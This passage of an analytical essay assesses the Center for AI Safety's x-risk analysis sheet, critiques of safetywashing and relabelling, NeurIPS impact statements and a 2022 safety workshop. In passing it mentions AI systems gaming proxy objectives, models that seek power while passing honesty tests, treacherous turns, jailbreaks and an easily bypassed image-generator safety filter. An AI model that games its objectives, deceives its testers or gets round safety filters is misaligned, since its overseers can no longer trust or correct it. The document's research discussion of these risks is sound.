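*Safetywashing* (2024) applies the same concern to benchmarks. It takes many models' scores on a set of capability tests and uses the single dimension along which the models differ most as a general capabilities score. It then calculates the correlation between the models' rankings on that score and their rankings on a safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 suggests that the benchmark mostly measures capability, and a negative one means that more capable models do worse on safety. This is a stricter check than an author's own opinion of the work.

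The boundary between safety and capabilities is still hard to draw. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts, and those who considered rules on how much companies invest in each commonly said that the two were hard to define and worried that companies would game the rules.

### Objections to the balance

Some researchers argue that they have to advance capabilities to study the problems that matter, since a model can't scheme unless it can reason. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are plenty of neglected safety problems to work on already, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities, as many people are already doing, and then study the results. This reply is strong for a university group, which couldn't influence the frontier much anyway, but weaker for a safety team at a company that is advancing capabilities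 itself.

Organisations that trust their own motives make a second argument, that they must build powerful AI before less careful competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. They add that even if someone could, putting the resources needed to stay ahead into safety instead might reduce the risk more.

"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" says least about the worry that safety research creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release systems earlier. In 2022, it answered that many companies had no credible safety effort, and that the community should be on guard against a false sense of security later. The largest developers have since set up safety teams and published safety frameworks, so that caution now applies to them.

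### The fifteen questions

The sheet turns all this into a form. Its first four questions call for written answers about the benefit of the work.

1. How is the work intended to reduce existential risks from advanced AI? The author sketches a case, preferably with likely objections or what it would take to change the author's mind.
2. Which hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes does it affect directly? The answer shows whether the author has an identifiable danger in view.
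3. Which contributing factors does it affect diffusely? This gives credit for indirect benefits, such as cheaper safety features.
4. In what future scenario could the research prevent the sudden, large-scale loss of life? The purpose is to separate work that could avert a catastrophe from work that is merely useful. An author without such a scenario may describe another large benefit.

The next four are boxes, and a tick is a warning sign about whether the work will last.

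5. Do the findings depend on strong theoretical assumptions or sensitive settings, or lack a demonstration on leading tasks or models? Fragile results are less likely to influence how people build advanced AI.
6. Is it implausible that a practical system could ever do the task much better than humans? If so, human-level AI may bring the ability along by itself and make today's work redundant.
7. Does the approach depend strongly on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability? This draws on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods backed by more computing tend to beat human handiwork. It also draws on the engineering maxim that a system that relies on human reliability is unreliable.
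8. Does the approach trade off strongly against intelligence or economic value? Companies under competitive pressure may then refuse to use it unless regulations force them.

The sheet then turns to the balance with general capabilities, starting with two written answers.

9. How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities? The simplest good answer is that it helps safety and has no appreciable side effect on capabilities.
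10. In what way does it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? The author has to play devil's advocate and name a drawback.

Ticks in the next four boxes suggest capabilities externalities.

11. Does the work advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
12. Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness? The list on the form is much longer than this.
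13. Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do the task? If it does, progress may come with general intelligence.
14. Does the work advance safety along with other capabilities, or as a consequence of advancing them?

Question 15 leaves space for clarifications and uncertainties. There is no total score, and according to the form, no single answer determines whether a paper is relevant to existential risk. The boxes in the blank version are crossed because the template uses a crossed box as its default symbol, so the crosses aren't model answers.

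### The form applied to adversarial training

Hendrycks and Mazeika completed sheets for five existing papers. One was *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues that introduced the standard form of adversarial training. In symbols, the method looks for network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

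As before, x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change, limited in size to ε. The loss, L, measures how wrong the network is. The inner step searches for the permitted change that increases the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the network to withstand it. This search makes training take much more computing than usual.

In answer to question 1, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a system gaming a proxy acts like an attacker, so a network trained to resist attacks would make a safer objective. They acknowledge that the usual measure of a change's size may not be relevant to such proxies, but respond that the training method is general and could work with a better measure. They add that advanced systems may also include visual components, which would need ordinary protection.

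The answer to question 2 lists reduced vulnerability, proxy gaming, proxy misspecification and AI that aggressively executes the wrong routines. The diffuse benefits under question 3 include defence in depth (several layers of protection), cheaper safety features and monitoring tools that resist attack. Another is a better safety culture, since the paper gave researchers a metric to compete on. With that last entry, field-building itself counts as a way to reduce existential risk.

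The scenario for question 4 lacks detail. An AI finds a way to score well on an objective without doing what people want, and the outcome could be catastrophic if the AI has significant power over human lives. This shows that a catastrophe is conceivable, which few sceptics would deny. But the scenario doesn't specify what the system controls or how anybody dies, which are the points they would dispute.

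Boxes 5 and 7 were left unchecked, meaning that the findings were not judged fragile and the method was not judged to depend strongly on manual work. A stricter author might have hesitated over box 5, given the doubt expressed in answer 1, but that box concerns the paper's findings, not their later use.

Box 6 has a tick, presumably because tiny changes to an image don't fool people, which leaves little room for a machine to do much better. This counts against the paper, since it suggests that human-level AI might solve the problem without help. Hendrycks and Mazeika comment on two other answers in question 15 but unfortunately not on this one, the most damaging on the sheet.

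They also tick box 8, because adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images and is slower and harder to implement. Most real-world image classifiers don't use it. In answer 9 they count the same loss of accuracy in the paper's favour, because a method that improves security while making models less capable clearly improves the balance between safety and capabilities. Both answers are correct, which is a problem for the whole idea. A safety method that makes models less capable is unlikely to speed up dangerous AI, but developers are unlikely to adopt it for the same reason. At the end of answer 9, they hope that companies will decide the added security is worth the drawbacks.

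In their red-team answer to question 10, Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. Boxes 11 to 14 are empty. Under question 15, they explain that they left boxes 11 and 12 unticked because the improvement was a one-off with limited potential and not part of this paper. They also say that researchers are working to reduce the costs behind the tick in box 8.

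This analysis is better than the usual paragraph of good intentions because it contains specific claims that a reader can dispute. But two people who took existential risk seriously wrote it about work by Madry and his colleagues, so it doesn't show what an unconvinced author would write about her own work.

The other completed sheets vary. For their own paper on moral behaviour in text-based games, Hendrycks and Mazeika say under question 10, the devil's-advocate question, that they made a widely used software library generate text faster, which helps capabilities research. For a theoretical paper on power-seeking, they answer it with "N/A". If they could skip a question they had devised themselves, a busy author with no interest in the subject surely could too.

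### What the form could do to an unconcerned author

A doctoral student might build a better anomaly detector without ever having thought about existential risk. To answer question 2, she has to look through a list of hazards, some of them probably new to her. She may discover that people have an argument connecting her work with deceptive systems, when she had assumed they had only a feeling. For question 4, she has to describe people dying on a large scale and say how her detector might prevent it. She would get much less from an agenda that leaves catastrophe implicit.

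Most authors are used to describing the benefits of their work, but to answer Question 10 she has to consider that hers might do harm. She doesn't need to believe in extinction risk to give a useful answer, since she can write about general capabilities alone. Answering could also change how she does research, for example by leading her to measure her model's ordinary accuracy as well as its detection performance.

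The exercise could also put a researcher off. If she writes out every step from a present-day detector to preventing an existential catastrophe, she may notice how many of the steps are guesses. Or she might copy the expected phrases from an earlier sheet without doing the analysis.

Hendrycks and Mazeika report no trial of the sheet with other authors, so they offer no evidence about which of these reactions is common. The sheet's wording makes authors less likely to consider it fairly. Question 1 is "How is this work intended to reduce existential risks from advanced AI systems?" To answer it as written, a person has to accept that such risks exist and that she meant to reduce them. Our student meant to publish a detector, so she can invent an intention, leave the space blank, or use it to reject the question.

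Question 9 has the same problem, since it asks how the work improves safety more than capabilities, not whether it does. Questions 2 and 3 are more careful and begin with "if". The form has no question about how likely the author thinks an existential catastrophe is, or whether she thinks the idea makes sense, so readers can't tell from a completed sheet whether she is convinced or just cooperating.

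This is a reasonable way to write a form for safety researchers who want to examine their own papers, which was its stated purpose. But it is a poor way to find out what the rest of the field believes, and it seems to skip the step that matters for persuading sceptics. A more neutral opening would ask whether the work raises or lowers existential risk from AI, and accept a reasoned "no".

### Who attached a sheet

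At least four papers by researchers without close ties to the Center include an x-risk sheet, including *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which tests systems such as chess programs for contradictions. There may be more, since nobody seems to have published a full count. People in or close to the Center attached sheets to at least five others. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which appeared in the same month as the guide, has one. So do *Representation Engineering* (2023), on AI transparency, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), on reducing malicious use by making models unlearn dangerous knowledge.

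The outside authors used the form in quite different ways. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) concerns reward modelling, in which a system learns what people want from their feedback. Its authors hoped to make the technique more capable so that it could help with tasks such as alignment research. Under question 10, they admitted that better reward modelling might bring capability gains in state-of-the-art systems and hasten existential risk, but they published anyway. The guide warns about this kind of mixed effect, and without the sheet readers might not have seen the authors acknowledge it so plainly.

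Other answers commit their authors to much less. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on training language models with human feedback, answers the question about direct effects by repeating the form's condition. It says that if the work directly reduces existential risks, it does so by offering a better way to align models with human preferences. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a non-technical paper, says that it hastens general capabilities only in the way any comprehensive model of society might. It is hard to imagine what evidence would count against that answer.

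The sheets from the Center's circle contain some of the more specific admissions. *The WMDP Benchmark* recognises that a test of dangerous knowledge could guide people who want to misuse it, and describes how sensitive information was removed. *HarmBench* (2024), a framework for testing how well language models refuse harmful requests, raises the possibility that automated attack tools could make AI more reliable and so encourage companies to give it more autonomy. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), which trained models to predict people's emotional responses to videos, concedes that such a hard task might lead to general improvements in video understanding.

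Nine papers in under two years is very few for a field of this size, even if the real total is several times higher. They are also little evidence of how the form affects people who aren't worried. *The Expertise Problem* gives improving safety as the motivation for the research, and anyone who voluntarily attaches several pages on existential risk to a technical paper was probably concerned already. *The Expertise Problem* also appeared in November 2022, a month before the NeurIPS workshop that offered cash for this kind of analysis, so money may have been another reason to include it.

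## The case that framing yields compliance, dilution or exclusion

A completed x-risk sheet is poor evidence that its author is worried about existential risk, and some of the critics who pointed this out shared the Center's fears. Others thought its list of safety topics was so broad that researchers could relabel their existing work as safety research. Some social scientists objected that talk of extinction drives useful people away and slights the people AI harms now. A narrower definition of safety would dilute the field less but exclude more people, so the Center can't fully satisfy all of these critics.

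### Filling in the form without meaning it

In July 2022, a few weeks after Hendrycks and Mazeika published their guide, Adam Scholl posted *Safetywashing* on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI. He compared parts of the AI industry to Chevron, which by his account spent little on a butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. He cited a start-up that wanted to train models to use every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl expected more people to exaggerate how much their projects helped with alignment as more money went into it.

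Hendrycks replied that he and Mazeika had introduced the x-risk sheet for this reason. He linked to a paper on forecasting that he and his colleagues had put online the day before, which had a sheet attached.

The sheets reminded one commenter, Bird Concept, of the safety questionnaires that psychology undergraduates complete before running a study. Most students did what they had wanted to do anyway and adjusted their answers just before the deadline, while the very conscientious ones used the forms to show how diligently they could tick boxes. Hendrycks's example sheet justified a forecasting paper by the help it might give political leaders in a turbulent world. Bird Concept had spent about two years building a platform where top forecasters answered questions about AI, and had stopped after concluding that the work didn't matter much for alignment. Bird Concept thought nearly any AI paper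 could be shown to help at that level of abstraction, "basically regardless of whether it actually does", and expected that if sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something, which would increase safetywashing.

Thomas Woodside, who worked for Hendrycks but was speaking for himself, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they were much more likely to exploit social influence, blog posts and vagueness. A sheet commits its author to one explanation that she can't adjust for each audience. Without one, the forecasters could still have told funders that their paper was relevant to safety, and Bird Concept would have had nothing in writing to attack. Woodside also expected that people whose "safety" papers were mostly about capabilities would have to admit it on the sheet or make an argument that others could show to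 be false. Because everyone answers the same questions, critics can attack weak answers, including those on subjects an author would rather not bring up.

This is a good defence if somebody reads the sheets critically. Woodside hoped that funders and reviewers would, and said that no sheet could help them if they only looked at which boxes were ticked. More importantly for recruitment, he conceded that he would be "a bit worried" if every conference included the sheets, and preferred to require them only for papers that claimed to be about AI safety or wanted safety funding. On those terms, he doubted that the sheets would make anyone start talking about safety. He was defending them as a check on people already in the field. But his exception for funding is a large one, because money is an obvious reason for an outsider to start talking about safety.

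### The NeurIPS impact statements of 2020

Nobody seems to have tried the x-risk sheet across a whole conference, but NeurIPS tried something similar in 2020. It required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors who thought the question didn't apply to them could say so. The organisers told authors they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement but might reject papers on ethical grounds, which left people unsure how much the statement mattered.

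Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and ranged from "Not applicable" to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. About 10 percent of papers opted out, including 25 percent of theory papers and 1 percent of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement longer than 60 words as a genuine attempt without checking it, so the other 90 percent had met a fairly low standard.

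Authors also emphasized benefits over harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Sixty percent of statements contained a synonym of "strength", but only 37 percent contained one of "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude proxy, since an author can mention hospitals, probably as a benefit, without using any of the listed words.

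Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 broader impact statements in random order and sorted their contents into themes, stopping when further statements added little. Thirty percent discussed efficiency, 24 percent bias, 21 percent robustness and reliability, and 19 percent privacy. Some authors declared that their work had no negative effects. Others described the benefits at length and added a single sentence of caution at the end, such as a warning that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses.

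Catastrophe isn't among the themes. A few authors may have mentioned it when asked an open question about consequences for society, but not enough to form a theme. This supports naming existential risk explicitly, because researchers in 2020 apparently didn't bring it up unprompted. It also shows that the subject was far from most of their minds, so a compulsory question about it would get empty answers.

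The most direct support for the compliance charge is a survey of 50 researchers by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, which both studies cite. Respondents were nonchalant about the statement and saw it as a burden. Most spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. Nanayakkara and colleagues also concluded that most authors probably wrote their statements towards the end of the research, when it was too late to change it. This was partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement after many projects were well under way.

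Some evidence supports a more generous reading. Three quarters of theory papers included a statement, although it was explicitly optional for them. In the small survey, 16 percent of respondents asked someone else for help, and some supporters of the requirement said they most valued having to think the question through. The GPT-3 paper had co-authors whose main contribution was the ethical analysis. Ashurst and colleagues blamed the poor statements largely on thin guidance and weak incentives, as nobody had set a standard of quality. They thought one year was too short a trial to judge the idea.

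The x-risk sheet would fix the guidance, since its questions are far more specific, but it does nothing about incentives. A prize fixes those only partly, because judges can reward a convincing analysis but can't tell whether its author believes it. The NeurIPS studies have the same limitation, since a worried author in a hurry might write much less than a cynical one with a good research assistant. The statements do show how little effort many people make when they have to write something and nothing depends on its quality.

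NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. Its 2021 organisers said that authors wanted more guidance but also more flexibility, and replaced the requirement with a checklist that included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit, and although authors got an extra page, they could use it for other things. A weaker version of the idea spread to CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) records that CVPR adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work. Hendrycks and Mazeika published their longer form, on a much less popular subject, a year after the field's best-known conference had dropped its short statement.

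### Relabelling existing work

The 2021 agenda attracted academics partly because they already studied some of its problems. A professor who had worked on image classifiers for ten years could join ML safety by rewriting the first paragraph of her grant application. If the Center then measured progress toward its 30 percent goal by counting safety papers, it would count hers even though her research had not changed.

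The best evidence that this kind of relabelling is easy comes from the Center itself. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and ten colleagues, including Mazeika and Hendrycks, wrote the 2024 paper that is also called *Safetywashing*. It measures how closely safety benchmarks follow general capabilities. To get the capabilities score for language models, they put the results of 12 tests on the same scale and arranged them in a matrix B with one row per model. Principal component analysis then finds PC₁, the direction along which the models differ most, and for model i

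capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Among the 26 chat models, this single direction accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in test results. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, and scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. For image models, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the capabilities score.

| Intended subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
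|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for naturally confusing photographs | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Recognition of everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Resistance to deliberately tricky text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Supervision of superhuman systems | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Bias against social groups | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
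| Confidence that matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resistance to automated jailbreaks | GCG | −28.4% |
| Resistance to computed changes to images | PGD | −41.8% |
| Ethical behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Refusal to echo the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. A safety benchmark with a higher correlation with capability is about as distinct from capability as one capability test is from another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a company could improve its "safety" results on those benchmarks by training a bigger model. The paper is unusually candid, since two of the benchmarks with the highest correlations, ImageNet-A and ETHICS, were Hendrycks's own earlier work.

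Calibration shows how an innocent choice of measure can cause this. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what happens, and it splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + p(1 − p), averaged over predictions

Here p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model always reports 95 percent confidence and is right 95 percent of the time, and another always reports 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. But their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the first model looks about five times as good only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, results on the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for the root-mean-square (RMS) error,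 which leaves out the second part.

Ren and colleagues suggest three ways capabilities work comes to count as safety work: people assume that whatever a famous safety researcher publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and applicants frame their projects to suit grantmakers. The paper doesn't count how often any of these happens. A correlation also can't establish a motive, since many people sincerely believed that a better TruthfulQA result meant a more honest model. The paper also leaves out anomaly detection, Trojans and transparency, which had no well-established benchmarks, although the first two were central to the Center's agenda.

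The Center's supporters can answer that a broad list does little harm if researchers have a test for what belongs on it. Adversarial robustness was an obvious candidate for relabelling because so many people already worked on it, but it does quite well on this test with the right benchmark. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), so a team that improves resistance has probably made progress that wouldn't have come from a bigger model alone. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, a later paper on agents that operate phones, also found only a weak link between ordinary competence and safe choices.

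Ren and colleagues doubt that asking authors to behave well is enough. Early research on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. The creators of BBQ, a test of social bias, included an easier set of questions for comparison with the real test, and Google DeepMind reported results on the easier set as a safety measure anyway. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks on which models can't improve simply by getting bigger. The x-risk sheet relies on authors to judge their own effect on capabilities. If researchers won't follow a convention about which number to report, they are unlikely to take more care over a 15-item form.

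### The objection from alignment theorists

Some alignment theorists, who try to work out in advance how a system much smarter than people would behave, think that even honest work on the Center's problems mostly misses the central difficulty. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining n − k to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result could be terrible even though the system met its objective. People can notice and close the loopholes a weak system finds, but a smarter system will find ones they haven't imagined. In new conditions, it may also keep its abilities without keeping the intended goal.

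If the theorists are right, measurable progress is a bad guide to what matters. Researchers who compete on benchmarks will pick problems that give quick feedback on today's models, and the fatal problem may give no feedback until it is too late. Scaling may solve adversarial robustness without dedicated research, since a superintelligence would hardly misread an image because of a few altered pixels. On the bleakest version of the view, protection against malicious users is also a distraction, because if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it makes no difference who builds it.

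Hendrycks and Woodside recorded similar criticisms of their own problem areas in 2022. One was that efforts to make models averse to power will inevitably fail, because power is useful for almost any goal. Another was that developers who select for models that are both powerful and honest might get models that seek power without knowing it, and that would pass any test of honesty.

People who work on the wrong problem may also stop looking for the right one. In a comment on Scholl's *Safetywashing*, MathiasKB described leaving a well-paid job to work on AI policy as a trainee in the European Parliament, with only a strained explanation of how this would lead to safe AI. Most of the people MathiasKB met in the field seemed to be making similar mistakes and justified their work by its indirect benefits, such as field-building. MathiasKB compared this to bans on plastic straws, which let people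 feel that they are doing something about the environment.

Woodside answered that indirect effects are often very large, and gave the example of a billionaire who funded AI safety research with money from a cryptocurrency exchange. He evidently meant Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, went bankrupt four months later. The example now suggests that indirect effects can be both large and very hard to predict, which supports MathiasKB's position at least as much as Woodside's.

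Ren and colleagues gave a harsher answer in 2024, calling alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning research. They accepted that speculation can identify ways for systems to fail, but objected to long chains of verbal reasoning about what deep learning will or won't do. For example, the same arguments support robustness research on both ANLI and automated jailbreaks, but performance on only one of them closely tracks capability. They also directed the charge of relabelling at scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. It was popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the two datasets they commonly used for it turned out to be effectively capability tests.

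This is a strong reply to anyone who claims to know without testing which problems scaling will solve. It doesn't refute the theorists' central worry, which is about systems more capable than any of the models tested. Correlations among chat models from 2024 can't show how such systems would behave. Hendrycks also wrote the paper's summaries of the arguments himself, under headings that call them "dubious", and the theorists would surely have put their case better.

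If the theorists are right, the Center's recruitment programme could move hundreds of researchers onto its list of problems, and even make them worry about the danger, yet do little to reduce it.

### Whom the talk of extinction leaves out

Other critics think the Center's fears already have too much influence. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) study the people around AI safety as sociologists might study any scientific community. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) and existential risk have merged into one community, which sustains itself by recruiting members and producing knowledge, each reinforcing the other. They examine this process in four places: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize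 competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues include prizes in their account, and a prize for explaining how a paper reduces existential risk goes to people who argue within that frame. Winners gain a credential, and their papers make the frame look better established. Everyone involved can be sincere, but the community's moral convictions become difficult to separate from its factual claims. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand this before they weigh those claims, especially now that the community's members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

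But every research community has its own prizes, founding texts and unexamined assumptions, and these don't make its conclusions false. The Center was also less closed than most of the groups described here. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. The Center took its argument to NeurIPS, where the audience was free to ignore it.

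Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public into thinking the field is only about doomsday, and create resistance to safety measures among people who reject predictions of existential catastrophe. To show how much safety work has other motives, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". After adding papers found through citations and removing those that didn't fit their criteria, they had 383, which they sorted into eight groups. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, while the smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers directly about existential risk.

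The review leaves little doubt that people can do safety research without thinking about extinction. But its search terms included "robust", so it was bound to find a lot of robustness research, and Scholl or Bird Concept might see the dilution they feared in the same 383 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out online forums and most work without peer review, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. They also had no data on researchers who stayed away because of the framing, so the claim about exclusion is plausible but untested.

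Hendrycks would have accepted much of this argument. He left extinction out of the 2021 agenda because he expected it to alienate academics, which is close to the first drawback on Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's list. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, in turn, say that existential risk remains a significant area of research and that they don't want to diminish it. The main disagreement is over the Center's next step, which was to raise extinction openly after ordinary problems had drawn people in. Some later evidence suggests that this would not alienate most experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But the survey may have attracted people who already thought AI risk was worth their time, and the subject was far more respectable by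 2025 than it had been in 2022.

A more basic question is whose suffering counts as a safety problem. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, written from the perspective of the global South, accuses wealthy parties in the North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and of attracting investment to a digital economy whose burdens fall on people elsewhere. Misinformation had already done damage in Kenya before large language models existed. The article objects mainly to ranking existential risk first and doesn't dismiss the risk itself.

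Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simplest definition that would include everyone, on which a project is AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find it in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. The Center's 2021 definition emphasised long-term and extreme risks, so someone working on biased hiring software could reasonably have wondered whether her work counted as AI safety.

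### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Much of this rests on the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. *Nature* made that claim in a 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

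They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how big their impact would be.

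The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The result most favourable to *Nature* came from the second experiment, where the headlines reduced the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, didn't reproduce it. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

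The simple version of the distraction claim, that people who worry about extinction worry less about bias or job losses, looks wrong for the general public. The claim may still hold for institutions. A person can rate both problems as serious, but a funder with one grant has to choose between them, as do workshop organizers with room for ten talks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

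*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is also sceptical of the institutional version. Critics say, for instance, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the talk. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money made people neglect present harms. Companies have their own reason to care about those harms, which damage their brands. This argument rightly puts the burden of proof on critics, but it only points out what they have failed to show and doesn't measure any effect.

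### The facts in dispute

Evidence couldn't resolve much of the disagreement about the Center's methods, because people differ over how much weight to give the future and what a superintelligence would be like. But the critics and the Center also make different predictions, which could be checked on four points.

- Do incentives bring out new work? Bird Concept would expect finished papers with a page about catastrophe added before the deadline, and the Center hoped for research that wouldn't otherwise exist. The dates could help to settle it. If a winning paper was already online before the organisers announced the prize, the prize paid for the page at most.

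- Do beliefs move? Headlines about extinction shifted the public's ratings a little, at least for the length of a survey. Nobody can assume the same of machine learning researchers, who have heard more of the arguments and have more at stake. Woodside, commenting as ThomasW, also pointed out that agreeing that an argument identifies an important problem is quite different from thinking that people should be working on it now. In a 2016 survey of researchers, over 60 percent gave one such problem a low priority for the present. The best test would be a version of Hoes and Gilardi's experiment in which some researchers read about Trojans as a security flaw, others read about them as practice for a treacherous turn, and both groups answer the same questions about catastrophe months later.

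- Does research change? An author's next three papers are better evidence than the statement at the end of this one. Nanayakkara and colleagues proposed interviewing authors and following their later work to see whether impact statements had any effect of this kind. Alignment theorists would add that a move from image generation to anomaly detection may not count for much.

- Was the programme the cause? A worried student is more likely to apply for a course on AI safety, and anyone who took part in 2022 or 2023 also lived through the release of ChatGPT. A rise in concern among participants means little without a comparison group, ideally people who applied at the same time and narrowly missed a place.

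## Whether prizes drew out work on catastrophic risk

The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 is the best place to check whether prizes merely pay researchers to add a page about catastrophe to papers they have already written, because the Center set aside $50,000 there for such pages. In the same years, the Center also ran contests that paid for research on closely related problems without asking entrants for their views on catastrophe.

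### The workshop

The workshop took place online on 9 December 2022, a week after the conference's in-person workshops in New Orleans. Papers were due by 30 September, and NeurIPS required all its workshops to notify authors of decisions by 20 October. The programme had two poster sessions and, according to NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022), a panel with Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh, all machine learning researchers at universities.

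The Center budgeted about $110,000 for the online workshop, of which $100,000 was prize money. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with risks from advanced AI, paid for some of the safety prizes at that year's NeurIPS. Its grant of $1,433,000 also covered a philosophy fellowship and a workshop on adversarial robustness, and the grant's public description doesn't give the amount for each.

The organisers adjusted their description of the workshop to the audience, as Hendrycks had done with the 2021 agenda. They told LessWrong readers that transparency research could help people understand the goals of advanced AI systems, and that alignment included making agents "corrigible", or willing to let people correct them. In the ML Safety Newsletter, which Hendrycks had designed for the broader field, they described monitoring as the detection of malicious use and unexpected functionality,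 and left out corrigibility. But they mentioned existential risk to both audiences when describing the prizes.

The Center doesn't seem to have published how many papers were submitted or accepted for 2022, but a newsletter writer interested in alignment picked out fifteen of the accepted ones. One found that the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, blocked only 17 concepts and was easy to get around. Others dealt with attacks on malware detectors, kinds of unusual input, and a better formula for predicting how models improve as they grow. Another traced the part of a language model that determines which person a sentence refers to. Only about four of the fifteen were about alignment as such, including one that found that debate didn't help people answer questions more accurately. The share among all accepted papers was probably lower, given the writer's interest in alignment.

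For a rough comparison, *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes an earlier workshop at another leading conference that aimed to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Five of its 35 accepted papers were about long-term safety. The 2022 workshop may have attracted a somewhat larger share, but a handful of papers chosen for being interesting isn't enough to establish that. A paper's subject also doesn't show whether its author wrote about catastrophe.

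### What the risk-analysis award paid for

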